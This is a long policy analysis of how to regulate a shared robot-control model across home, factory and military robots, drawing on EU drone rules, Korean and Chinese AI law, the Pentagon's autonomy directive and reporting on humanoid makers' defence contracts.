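A 10-kilogram arm with all its mass moving at 0.25 metres a second carries about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, enough for a gentle nudge. Doubling the speed would quadruple the energy. If Model R's home humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres when it falls, gravity releases about 470 joules (60 × 9.8 × 0.8), roughly 1,500 times the energy of the arm at its original speed. Neither figure depends on how the developer trained the model.

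A laboratory can check a robot's mass, force and speed before it goes on sale, which leaves the robot maker little room to dispute the result. Classifying by physical power also handles a shared model sensibly, because the same weights would be in Class I in a small, slow arm and in Class II in a large, fast one. But Model R itself has no class, so a scheme based on physical power alone would give duties to the robot maker and none to the developer.

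Two classes are also too few. The UR3e, one of the smaller arms sold for work beside people, weighs about 11 kilograms and can move at a metre a second, so it shares Class II with machines that lift car bodies. The standard also covers only industrial robots, not consumer products, medical robots or military robots. Lawmakers applying the idea to the home humanoid would need new classes and probably a separate measure for falling.

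The fenced factory arm is the clearest example of a machine whose class overstates its risk. It is in Class II because it could harm a person standing next to it, although the fence and the safety controller keep people away. The class describes the machine as sold, and an integrator may make it much safer afterwards.

A force limit misses hazards that come from what a weak robot can hold or switch on. A Class I arm that pushes a screwdriver with 50 newtons against one square millimetre of skin produces a pressure of 50 megapascals, or about 500 times atmospheric pressure. It could also hand a child a bottle of bleach or turn on a gas hob. Force measurements can't detect these errors of judgement, because both actions need far less force than the limit allows.

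### Grading what the robot can do

Tests of ability come closest to what people usually mean by capability. A Chinese industry standard from 2025 grades the intelligence of humanoid robots from L1 to L5, based on how well they perceive and understand their surroundings, make decisions and learn, carry out tasks, and work with people. Such a grade would let a buyer compare two humanoids, and it reflects a robot's behaviour much more closely than a count of arithmetic operations does.

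Other proposals grade autonomy. In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues suggested six levels for medical robots in *Science Robotics*. At level 0 the surgeon controls every movement, and at level 5 the robot performs a whole operation without a human. The levels in between depend on who chooses the plan and who oversees it. These levels help a regulator ask about supervision, but a robot's level depends on the deployment as much as the model. Weave's laundry robot would be at a lower level with a remote operator watching than with nobody on call, even if the model's weights were the same.

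Greater skill can make a robot safer. Suppose one version of Model R makes 90% of its movements without error and another makes 99.9%. If the errors are equally dangerous, the more capable version is a hundred times safer per movement. A scheme that assigned stricter tiers to higher capability grades would therefore put the safer version in the stricter tier.

The case for putting more capable robots in stricter tiers is stronger when the concern is deliberate misuse, since a robot that can open locks is more useful to a burglar than one that can't. Owners may also trust a skilled robot enough to leave it alone with a child. A high capability grade can therefore support a looser tier if the regulator is worried about clumsiness, or a stricter one if the worry is misuse and misplaced trust.

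Grading by capability could impose unnecessary duties on a small wheeled robot that gets a high grade because it understands speech and plans well, even though it can barely push open a door, and might exempt a heavy humanoid that gets a low grade because it often loses its balance. Because success rates vary so much between tasks, a legal grade would also need a fixed set of test tasks that the developer couldn't choose or train for.

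The leading AI developers already sort their own models into tiers by tested capability. Their frontier safety frameworks list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they add when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covered harmful manipulation and the possibility that a model might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2025 policy concentrated on weapons and AI research. None of the three set a threshold for controlling a robot, although Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both tested their models on robots.

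This omission makes sense because the frameworks are meant for harm on a very large scale, and a single robot can hurt only the people near it. But a fleet could cause widespread physical harm if, for example, 50,000 home robots received the same faulty update overnight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes slightly further than the companies do, since it lists control of physical systems among the capabilities that providers of models with systemic risk should consider. However, the code is voluntary, and that part of it doesn't apply to a model of Model R's size unless the Commission designates the model.

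Testing for specific failures would be more useful than grading overall skill for finding flaws that Model R's robots might share. The load-limit questions that Jindal and colleagues gave general models are a good example. Such a test could also mislead. A model that refuses to lift any heavy object would pass but be useless, and one that answers correctly on a screen may still lift a crate that exceeds the limit when it controls an arm.

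A model that outputs only movements can't answer written questions, so testers would have to put it in a real or simulated robot and watch what it does. To have 95% confidence that it breaks the limit less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. These would be easy to run in simulation. On a real robot, at one trial a minute, they would take 50 hours, a modest burden for a developer with three customers, though the result would strictly apply only to the robot body tested.

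## Combining use and capability in one scheme

A hybrid scheme can pair tests of the shared weights with duties that depend on where each robot works, but lawmakers have to decide how the two parts fit together. The EU's drone rules are a well-developed example, based on both what an aircraft can do and where it flies.

### How the EU classifies drones

Manufacturers label each drone with a class based on its mass and features, and the label stays the same wherever the drone flies. The product rules on EUR-Lex (2025) set out seven classes. For four of them, the table shows where the drones may fly without a permit and the main limits, which are taken from the *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

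| Class | Main limits | Where it may fly without a permit |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g; at most 19 m/s | Over bystanders, but not crowds |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules to the head on impact; at most 19 m/s | Near bystanders, but not intentionally over them |
| C2 | Under 4 kg; a low-speed mode of at most 3 m/s | 30 m from bystanders, or 5 m in low-speed mode |
| C3 | Under 25 kg; under 3 m across | Away from bystanders, and 150 m from built-up areas |

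A drone's operating category depends on the flight. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), a flight in the "open" category needs no permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within the pilot's sight and within 120 metres of the ground, keep away from crowds and drop nothing. A flight that breaks any of these conditions normally falls into the "specific" category, and the operator must assess the risk and get an authorisation. The "certified" category covers flights such as those carrying passengers, which need a certified aircraft and operator.

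For flights in the specific category, EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) provides a scored risk assessment called SORA. Its target is less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If L is the number of times per hour that the operator loses control, and q is the chance that one such loss kills a bystander, the target is

L × q < 10⁻⁶

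If one in 1,000 losses of control killed someone, the operator would be allowed to lose control no more than once in 1,000 hours. A parachute that cuts the chance of a death by 90% would relax this limit to once in 100 hours.

Operators look up risk classes instead of estimating L and q themselves. The ground risk class depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people per square kilometre below it, and one step up usually means about ten times the risk. The air risk class, from a to d, reflects the chance of meeting a manned aircraft. A table then combines the two classes into an assurance level from I to VI.

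### One drone on five flights

The table shows five flights of a C2 drone that weighs 3.5 kilograms, measures 0.9 metres across and flies at up to 20 metres a second. The last four are beyond the pilot's sight and get no credit for safeguards on the ground. All four are assumed to be in air risk class b. Over towns, that class would typically require observers who watch for other aircraft.

| Flight | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Evidence about the drone's design |
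|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing a roof, in sight, 30 m from bystanders | None needed | None (open category) | C2 label |
| Over a closed test site | 1 | II | Designer's statement |
| Over farmland, under 50 people per km² | 3 | II | Designer's statement |
| Over a suburb, under 5,000 people per km² | 5 | IV | Report from EASA verifying the design |
| Over a city centre, under 50,000 people per km² | 6 | V | Type certificate, as for a manned aircraft |

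The same aircraft needs no authorisation for one job, but for another it needs much the same approval as an airliner's design. The operator can also lower the level by adding safeguards. Over the suburb, the ground risk class drops by one point because most people are indoors and the drone is too light to break through a roof. A well-tested parachute lowers it by another point, so the class falls from 5 to 3 and the level from IV to II.

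At level IV, the operator must show that the flight meets all 17 of EASA's safety objectives, from crew training to aircraft reliability. At level II, only 11 remain. The six that drop out all concern the aircraft's design, so a low-risk flight reduces the designer's work more than the operator's.

EASA grades each safeguard on how much it reduces the risk and how well the applicant has proved this, then uses the lower grade. An excellent parachute gets a low grade if the only evidence for it is the applicant's word. This is a good rule to copy for robots, because a claim that a model "detects people" is easy to make but expensive to test.

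### What doesn't carry over to robots

The target itself doesn't suit home robots. The 50,000 home robots in the earlier calculation work a combined 100,000 hours a day. At one death per million hours, they would kill someone every ten days, or about 37 people a year, and no regulator would accept that from a household robot. EASA counts deaths partly because they are well defined and rarely go unreported. Home robots would probably cause far more bruises, burns and broken bones than deaths, so their target would have to include injuries.

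SORA also protects only people who aren't involved in the flight. Those who are involved must agree to the risk after the operator has explained it, which a factory worker can do to some extent but a toddler can't. EASA leaves privacy and security out of the score, although both matter for a robot that carries cameras around a house.

SORA's most important gap for a shared model is that it scores one operation at a time. A thousand operators could fly drones with the same faulty autopilot, and each could still have a good assessment. EASA recommends looking for common failures when several drones fly together, as in a light show, but not across unrelated operators. A scheme for robot models therefore needs a separate layer for the model's weights.

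### South Korea's two separate tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also sorts AI by both use and capability. Its use-based tier covers "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring and loans. A business that supplies such a system must manage its risks, plan for human oversight, protect users and keep records of these measures. The capability-based tier covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet further conditions set by decree. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to incidents.

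The two tests are independent, so a robot can meet neither. Model R falls far below the compute threshold. Neither housework nor ordinary factory work is on the list of high-impact areas, so the home humanoid and the factory arm fall outside the use-based tier as well. The government can add areas by decree, which would be a fairly simple way to bring in home robots. Even then, the Act would not require anyone to test Model R's weights for all its customers.

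Korea's scheme is suited to dangers that come mainly from very large models and a known set of sensitive decisions. Most robot models are small, and their danger comes from the combination of the robot's body, its location and the people nearby. The drone rules handle this better because they combine the aircraft's size and speed with the population density below it in a single score.

### What China's review of a robot model examined

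In June 2026 the state-backed Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center announced that two of its models had passed a review by the city's internet regulator. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Humanoid Robot Center Secures Regulatory First with Dual Foundational AI Approvals* (2026) describes them as the country's first approved generative AI models built specifically for robots. TianHu interprets scenes and plans long tasks. WoWu is a world model, which predicts physical events, such as whether two objects will collide.

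The approval came under China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI services, which are general rules for services that generate text, images, audio, video and similar content for the public. The national standard for such services lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that threatens the state, but it doesn't list physical errors by a robot, such as dropping a pan. Developers test for the listed risks largely by asking the model questions and checking its answers.

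The centre's tests apparently went further than this. According to ChinaTechNews, the vetting used more than 100,000 simulated cases across homes, factories and care for the elderly, and examined where the data came from, whether the content was safe and how the models behaved in unusual situations. If the centre split the cases evenly and saw no failures, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate in each setting was below about 1 in 11,000 simulated cases. But the article gives no pass rate and doesn't mention tests of force, speed or stopping distance on a real robot.

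ChinaTechNews also credits Beijing with safety rules "tailored specifically for physical robotic reasoning". That seems too generous, since the measures it names are the ones that apply to chatbots. The centre may have added the tests for homes and factories on its own initiative. If so, the next developer could leave them out.

Even so, the order of events is useful for a hybrid scheme. The models went through one review covering three settings before the centre began selling access to them, when nobody yet knew which robots the buyers would connect. A baseline test of Model R would be similar.

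Standards for the machines are developing separately. China's 2026 standard system for humanoids and embodied intelligence has six parts, covering common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Liu points out that it sets priorities for standards but doesn't require regular reports on where robots are working. The model review and the machine standards could be combined in a hybrid scheme, but so far nothing like SORA connects them. A robot maker can't tell from a model's approval how much testing a heavy robot needs for use in a house with children.

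### A grid for robot models

A workable hybrid for robots could combine duties on the model, as in China's practice, with a joint score, as in the drone rules. The grid below is an illustration, and a regulator would need accident data to set its boundaries.

The baseline applies to any model that a developer supplies for controlling robots, whatever its training compute, and has three parts.

The developer documents which robot bodies and tasks the training data covered, how long the model takes to react to a new image, and the conditions in which it is known to fail. The developer also gives each set of weights a version number so that an investigator can find other robots running the same weights.

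**Hazard tests.** The developer tests the weights for failures that matter in almost any setting, such as lifting more than a stated load, carrying out a harmful instruction or failing to detect a person's hand. The developer also counts the safe tasks the model refuses, because otherwise a model that never moves would pass. If a model outputs only movements, the developer runs the tests in simulation and on at least one real robot.

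Incident reports from all settings go into one collection, sorted by model version. Aviation already has a list of events to report. Unmanned Airspace, a drone traffic news site, reproduces one that includes exceeding the manufacturer's limits and misunderstanding which automatic mode the drone is in. Both events have obvious equivalents for a robot arm.

Pooling these reports can reveal a flaw much sooner. Suppose a flaw in Model R hurts someone once in 500,000 robot hours. The factory fleet in the earlier example works 10,000 hours a day, so an inspector who sees only factory reports would wait 50 days on average for the first injury. With reports from homes as well, the average wait would fall to four and a half days, and the factories could learn of the flaw before it hurts any of their workers.

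The added duties depend on who can be within the robot's reach while it moves, and on the most energy it could release in one movement or fall. The lightest column uses the ISO Class I limits for industrial arms. The 80-joule boundary, which comes from the C1 drone label, separates light robots from heavy ones. Robots below it can still be unsafe, since a much weaker blow can injure a small child.

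| Who can be within reach | Within Class I limits | Above Class I, under 80 joules | 80 joules or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because a barrier or sensor stops the robot first | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Trained adults | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Anyone, including children | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

Energy doesn't measure the danger of handing a child bleach or turning on a gas hob. The robot therefore moves up one level, to a maximum of 4, if its work gives it access to blades, heat, dangerous chemicals or the switches that control them.

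Each level adds to the one below it:

| Level | Added duty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the operating domain and declare that the robot is safe within it |
| 2 | Give the authority the test results behind the declaration |
| 3 | Have an outside body check the functions that stop the robot or limit its movements |
| 4 | Have an outside body check all the safety tests, including trials at a sample of real sites, before sale |

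Which firm has to do each of these things is a separate decision, and the grid works with several answers to it.

### Writing an operating domain

An operating domain has to be specific enough that somebody can tell when the robot has left it, for example "level floors, loads up to 3 kilograms, no open stairs" rather than "suitable for family homes."

EASA's method for describing a flight area is a good template. The operator marks out the space for normal flight, then a contingency volume around it, where the crew must bring the drone back or land it. A ground buffer surrounds both, and the drone should come down there if the crew loses control. The operator scores the flight by the most crowded part of all three zones, not the average. The equivalent rule for a robot would be to score the riskiest moment of the day. A house that a toddler visits for ten minutes would count as a house with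 a toddler, unless the robot is off during the visit.

For the factory robot, normal work takes place inside a marked line. The width of the buffer depends on how far the arm and a person can move towards each other before the arm stops:

d = vₐt + ½vₐb + vₚ(t + b)

Here vₐ is the arm's speed, vₚ is the person's walking speed, t is the time the system takes to react and b is the braking time. Suppose the arm moves at 2 metres a second and brakes in 0.3 seconds, while the person walks at 1.6 metres a second. A laser scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds needs a buffer of about 1.1 metres. If the robot relies on Model R to detect the person, and the model takes half a second to switch to a new chunk of actions, the buffer must be about 2.6 metres. A real installation would add a margin for sensor errors and for a person reaching forward.

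A home rarely has room for such a buffer. A 1.6-metre-tall humanoid can hit anything within about that distance if it falls, which covers much of an ordinary living room. The maker has to limit the harm in other ways, such as a lower speed, a lighter body or a rule that the robot works only in empty rooms.

The maker also can't describe each customer's house in advance. Drone operators have a similar problem when they fly at many sites, and EASA allows a "generic location" authorisation if the operator has sound procedures for choosing and marking out each site. A humanoid could do the same by checking the home during set-up. If it found open stairs, it would tell the owner to fit a gate and wouldn't start until the gate was in place.

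### Proving an operating domain

The maker has to prove that the robot is safe when all the stated conditions hold, and that it detects when one of them no longer holds.

Safety trials must take place in the domain where the robot will be used. For a factory cell, this can mean testing many movements at one site, while for homes the number of different homes matters more. A maker who tests the robot in 59 randomly chosen eligible homes without a serious problem can be 95% confident that it works safely in at least 95% of eligible homes. If the true share were lower, the chance of that result would be below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Serious problems could still occur in up to 2,500 of 50,000 homes, so the trials can't replace incident reports after sale.

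To show that the robot notices when it leaves the domain, testers must deliberately break the domain's conditions. They give the robot a 5-kilogram pot when the limit is 3 kilograms, dim the lights, leave a gate open or send a child-sized dummy into the room. Testing ten conditions 300 times each takes 3,000 trials. If the robot responds correctly every time, it probably misses each kind of change less than 1% of the time.

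The robot also needs a safe state to enter when a condition fails. A factory arm can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid that loses power may collapse, so it might have to put down what it is carrying and kneel. Tests have to show that it can do this both on a flat floor and halfway up a step.

### Model R's robots in the grid

All of Model R's robots share one set of baseline documents, hazard tests and incident reports. Their levels differ.

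Suppose the fenced factory arm's moving parts have an effective mass of 60 kilograms and move at 2 metres a second, giving them 120 joules of kinetic energy. The arm is at level 2 because nobody can be within reach. If the factory removes the fence and relies on a scanner to slow the arm near trained workers, the arm moves to level 3.

The home humanoid releases about 470 joules in a fall, and children may be nearby, so it is at level 4. The maker could bring it down to level 2 by letting it work only when sensors confirm that the room is empty. But a family might bypass the sensors to get the dishes done during dinner, so the maker would have to show that this is hard to do before the robot could qualify for level 2.

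The table compares the results with those of simpler schemes. The compute column assumes that Model R counts as a general-purpose model.

| Robot | EU tier by use | EU tier by compute | Physical power | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory arm | Not high-risk | Ordinary general-purpose model | Above Class I limits | Baseline and level 2 |
| Factory arm beside trained workers, with a conventional scanner | Not high-risk | Ordinary general-purpose model | Above Class I limits | Baseline and level 3 |
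| Home humanoid for housework | Not high-risk | Ordinary general-purpose model | Above Class I limits | Baseline and level 4 |
| Small walking toy | Probably high-risk | Ordinary general-purpose model | Within Class I limits | Baseline and level 2 |

Every scheme based on a single criterion puts the fenced arm and the humanoid in the same tier. EU law, which classifies by use, leaves both out of the high-risk class. A scheme based on training groups them because they share a training run, and one based on the machine's power groups them because both are powerful. Only the grid separates them, because its tiers depend on both the machine's energy and the people around it.

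Lawmakers could move the humanoid up a tier without adopting a hybrid scheme, but the three robot makers that use Model R would still have no shared test of its weights. The toy's drop to level 2 will worry some people, but toy law's own checks on sharp edges and small parts would still apply alongside the grid.

The result for the humanoid is only as reliable as the boundary between the columns. A 15-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops half a metre when it falls releases about 74 joules, which puts it just inside the middle column and at level 3. Makers will design robots around that boundary, as drone makers have done with 249-gram aircraft. The incentive is mostly helpful, since a lighter robot does less damage when it falls on someone.

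### Whether a hybrid doubles the paperwork

Critics of hybrid schemes can fairly cite the drone rules as an example. A 2026 call for simpler rules, reproduced by Unmanned Airspace, describes many urban flights within the pilot's sight as repetitive and low-risk. These flights still need a full SORA assessment, which causes long approval times and a heavy burden on operators and authorities.

Writing the assessment once for common jobs would solve part of the problem. The drone rules already do this with standard scenarios. The operator declares that it will follow a fixed list of precautions and can start once the authority confirms that the declaration is complete. A standard domain for robots might be "fenced cell, parts under 5 kilograms, certified gate switch". Thousands of factories could use it without preparing a new assessment.

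A shared baseline can also reduce testing. The earlier load-limit test took 50 hours on one robot, so Model R's three makers would need 150 hours if each ran it in full. If the developer runs it once and each maker adds a five-hour check on its own robot, the total is 65 hours. The saving depends on how well the first result applies to other robot bodies. It disappears if each maker's check takes more than about 33 hours, and there is no saving if the developer has only one customer. The authorities also have to accept each other's evidence, which they don't always do.

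### Whether layers confuse people

A drone pilot may have to understand class C2, subcategory A2 and assurance level II, which are three different things. In September 2026 EASA proposed lowering the threshold for registering operators from 250 grams to 100 and requiring drones above the new threshold to broadcast their identity. Fred (2026) warns in *Réglementation européenne*, an article on a French drone site, that the changes will make already complex rules even denser.

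For the public, though, most of this can fit into a few sentences. EASA's *What are the requirements under the subcategories of the ‘open’ category?* tells owners in plain language where each class may fly. The owner of a C2 drone learns that it may fly in town at a safe distance from bystanders, without needing to know about ground risk classes. A home robot's label could be as short: one floor, no open stairs, keep children out of the room.

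Better still, the maker can build the limit into the machine. A C0 drone can't climb more than 120 metres above its take-off point, so its owner can't break that limit by misreading a table. A robot could be built not to lift a load that is too heavy, or to slow down when somebody enters the room. This doesn't work for every condition, since a robot may be unable to detect that the bottle it is holding contains bleach. The remaining confusion would fall mostly on makers and integrators, who have staff to deal with it.

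### Whether the baseline is too heavy for small developers

If the baseline included five hazard tests of 50 hours each, a developer would need 250 hours of testing, or a little over ten days with one robot running around the clock. A company with three paying customers can manage that, but it could give a university group that releases its weights for free a good reason not to release them.

Exemptions should depend on people's exposure to the robots rather than on the size of the company or model. A one-billion-parameter copy of Model R could repeat the original's mistakes with a fraction of its training compute, and a small developer's robot can be as dangerous to a toddler as a large developer's. Research behind a barrier could be exempt, as could a model running on a handful of robots with trained staff beside them. The full baseline would apply once the developer supplies the model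 for use around the public or the fleet passes a set number of hours.

A public set of simulated tests would lower the cost further, though developers would soon train their models to pass it unless the authority kept some tests secret. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could reuse the original results and repeat only the tests its changes are likely to affect.

The drone rules also suggest exemptions may not last. DroneXL (2026) reports that the move to 100 grams would bring nearly every camera drone in Europe under mandatory registration, training and remote identification. A small robotics company that relies on an exemption should expect the threshold to move, and would be wise to keep test records from the start.

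## Handling military and security customers

Model R's third customer builds a supply robot for an army. In the grid above, that robot would share its hazard tests and incident reports with the home and factory robots. Existing law doesn't require this, because the EU's AI rules mostly don't apply to armies and the main US directive covers weapons, not supply robots.

### What the EU exempts

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not on who the user is. A private contractor running supply robots for an army is exempt, but an army that uses AI to rank applicants for civilian cleaning jobs may not be, because hiring cleaners isn't obviously a military purpose.

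Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, deals with systems that cross the line between civilian and military use. Applied to Model R's robots, it gives these results:

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The maker sells the supply robot only to armies | No |
| The maker sells the same robot to armies and warehouses | Yes, for the maker, although the army's own use stays exempt |
| An army buys a factory robot that its maker sells to civilians | Not to the army's use |
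| An army lends its supply robots to a town after a flood | Yes, for as long as the civilian use lasts |

In the flood case, the recital makes whoever uses the robot for the new purpose responsible for compliance, unless the robot already complies. A town council that borrows ten robots for a week can't reconstruct how the developer trained the model. But the burden would usually be small, because carrying sandbags isn't a high-risk use.

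Law enforcement isn't exempt, and Annex III lists systems that authorities use to detect people in border control. A humanoid that patrols an EU border looking for people would therefore be high-risk from December 2027, unless the government could show that the patrol served only national security. Governments have an incentive to claim this, but the claim alone may not be enough. In a 2020 case about phone data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

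The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed and built for military or police purposes, so a purpose-built police robot can fall outside machinery law but inside the AI Act. A standard factory arm that an army buys unchanged stays under machinery law.

### Whether the exemption reaches the shared model

The military exemption in Article 2(3) covers AI systems, and the Act treats general-purpose AI models separately from the systems built on them. Two neighbouring exemptions, for scientific research and for testing before sale, cover both systems and models, which makes it hard to read the military exemption as covering models too. If Model R counts as general-purpose, its developer therefore keeps its duties under the Act for as long as it supplies civilian robot makers, regardless of how the army uses its copy.

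A version that the developer fine-tunes only for the army is a harder case. The European Commission tends to treat later versions from the same developer as part of one model. But Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and a government could argue that a model trained on classified recordings falls under those powers. A court would probably accept that argument for the army's version but not for the base model.

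The developer must still publish a summary of its training data, which could be awkward if recordings from army depots are used to train the base model, as recordings from Weave's laundromat were. The developer would have to mention that source in some form or keep the recordings out of the shared model.

The exemption also means that the army doesn't have to share accident reports. Suppose it runs 200 supply robots for 10 hours a day, which adds 2,000 robot hours to the 110,000 that the home and factory fleets work. For a flaw that hurts someone once in 500,000 hours, the average wait for the first injury is:

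- 250 days with army reports alone
- 4.55 days with civilian reports alone
- 4.46 days with all the reports together

Civilian help would let the army learn of the flaw about eight months sooner, but the army's help would let civilians learn of it only about two hours sooner. The developer could therefore preserve most of the benefit by sending warnings to the army without asking for anything in return. The exception is a flaw that appears mainly in dust, in darkness or under deliberate jamming. Soldiers would probably encounter it first, and households might never hear about it.

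### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

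The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* describes this as requiring a human in the loop, which is a common misreading. A weapon that picks its own targets can meet the standard. It normally needs realistic testing, and approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals for an urgent military need, and some weapons don't need them, such as supervised systems that defend a base against sudden attack.

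Model R's supply robot isn't a weapon system, so the directive doesn't cover it, even if it carries ammunition. If the army mounted a gun on it and an operator chose every target, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon and normally wouldn't need the senior approvals. If the robot chose the targets itself, it would need those approvals. The directive classifies the complete weapon by what it does without a person, so the model's weights could be almost the same in all three cases.

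The distinction already matters for humanoids. Foundation, a San Francisco company that makes a humanoid called Phantom, has a stated policy that operators keep the final say over lethal decisions. But the company also wants its robots to need less remote operation over time, which The Next Web sees as in tension with that policy. If an armed Phantom began choosing its own targets, it would need the senior approvals unless an exception applied.

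The directive binds only the Pentagon, not the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which polices the border. It is also internal policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a new law.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider a possible basis for a binding agreement, as Travers (2026) explains in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*.

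The UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the existing treaty's 128 parties couldn't agree on specific terms for the negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour. But the conference decides by consensus, so a few objections are enough to block a mandate, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

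Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure would leave civilians dangerously exposed to fast-moving military technology. Supporters of a treaty can still seek one through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In November 2025, one of its committees backed negotiations by 156 votes to 5, according to The Next Web. A treaty made that way would bind only the countries that joined. In the 1990s, states frustrated with this same convention wrote a separate ban on landmines, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

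The general laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, still apply to every weapon. But even a successful treaty would probably not have covered Model R in an army depot, because the robot moves crates and the negotiators' draft dealt with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

### Humanoid makers with customers on both sides

Several humanoid makers already court both civilian and military customers, although the most famous example turns out to be much smaller than reported.

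In April 2026, Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* reported that Foundation had won a $24 million Pentagon contract to test humanoid robots for breaching enemy sites. Semafor also reported the deal. But according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), federal spending records show no such contract with Foundation, only four contracts worth a total of $3.22 million with its subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics.

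HigherGov's *N0001425C2410* (2025), a procurement record, lists a contract of almost exactly the reported size, which the Office of Naval Research awarded in August 2025 for a humanoid that can work outdoors in cities. It is worth up to $24,817,299, of which the Navy committed $1.3 million at the start. The recipient is the Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition, a research partner of Boardwalk. The reported $24 million is therefore probably the ceiling of the institute's research contract.

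One other count, of at least $18 million in military contracts, doesn't fit this explanation. eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) cites it from a review of federal data by the broadcaster NBC Bay Area. That figure and the $3.22 million can't both measure the same thing. The reviewers may have counted contract ceilings or partners' awards.

Foundation's reported deployment in Ukraine is also doubtful. The company said in February 2026 that it had sent two robots there for testing. A journalist who travelled with the team told Focal News that the robots never crossed the border, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. In July a Phantom failed to finish loading mortar shells within 15 minutes. Foundation says it is discussing up to 1,000 humanoids with Israel's military, but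 IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels* (2026) notes that nobody has announced an agreement.

Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told Sacra, an investment research firm, that the company builds robots for factories and logistics as well as defence, and that its first fleet would go to a carmaker. Sacra describes the defence versions as a separate product line, and expects that Foundation could license its software to other robot makers once its model is good enough. Foundation would then be in the same position as Model R's developer. No public evidence shows whether Foundation's factory and military robots use the same model weights.

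The border talks are at an even earlier stage. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the US government is meeting humanoid companies and that any contracts are some way off. Pathak says Foundation has shown DHS officials a Phantom that could patrol rough terrain and flag possible crossings. In *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), a DHS spokesperson replies that the department has no pilot, non-contractual agreement or active prime contract with the company.

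The best-supported case is small. On 1 December 2026 the US Air Force awarded $1,999,698 to Asylon, a robotics company, for an 18-month project at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026), Asylon will connect Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, to a fleet of drones and four-legged robots that inspect aircraft. Agility supplies only the robot. Digit also moves containers in commercial warehouses, so the same type of machine serves commercial and military customers, but it is again unclear whether the same learned model does.

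The Air Force wants one person to supervise five or more robots. Suppose each robot needed help 8% of the time, like Weave's laundry robot, and the interruptions were independent. Two or more of the five would need the supervisor at once about 5% of the time:

1 − 0.92⁵ − 5 × 0.08 × 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.054

That comes to about 26 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Such a delay hardly matters for a parked aircraft, but it would matter a great deal if the robots carried guns and the supervisor provided the human judgment that the Pentagon's directive requires.

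| Case | What the evidence supports | Civilian customers | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation and the Pentagon | $3.22 million in contracts through a subsidiary; no $24 million contract of its own | First fleet planned for a carmaker | Unknown |
| Foundation and DHS | A pitch and talks, by the company's account; no agreement | As above | Unknown |
| Digit at the US Air Force | An award of just under $2 million to Asylon | Warehouses | Unknown |

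Demand is likely to grow. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* that in September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the former minister, set a goal of fielding humanoid-like robots within six months and mounting an attack without foot soldiers within twelve. For now, armies mostly use robots with wheels, tracks or four legs, which are cheaper than a $150,000 Phantom and less likely to fall over.

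### Company pledges and licence terms

In October 2022 six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. They also agreed to review customers' intended uses when possible. The pledge covers the software that makes the robots work, which suits a shared model quite well because the promise applies whichever machine runs the software.

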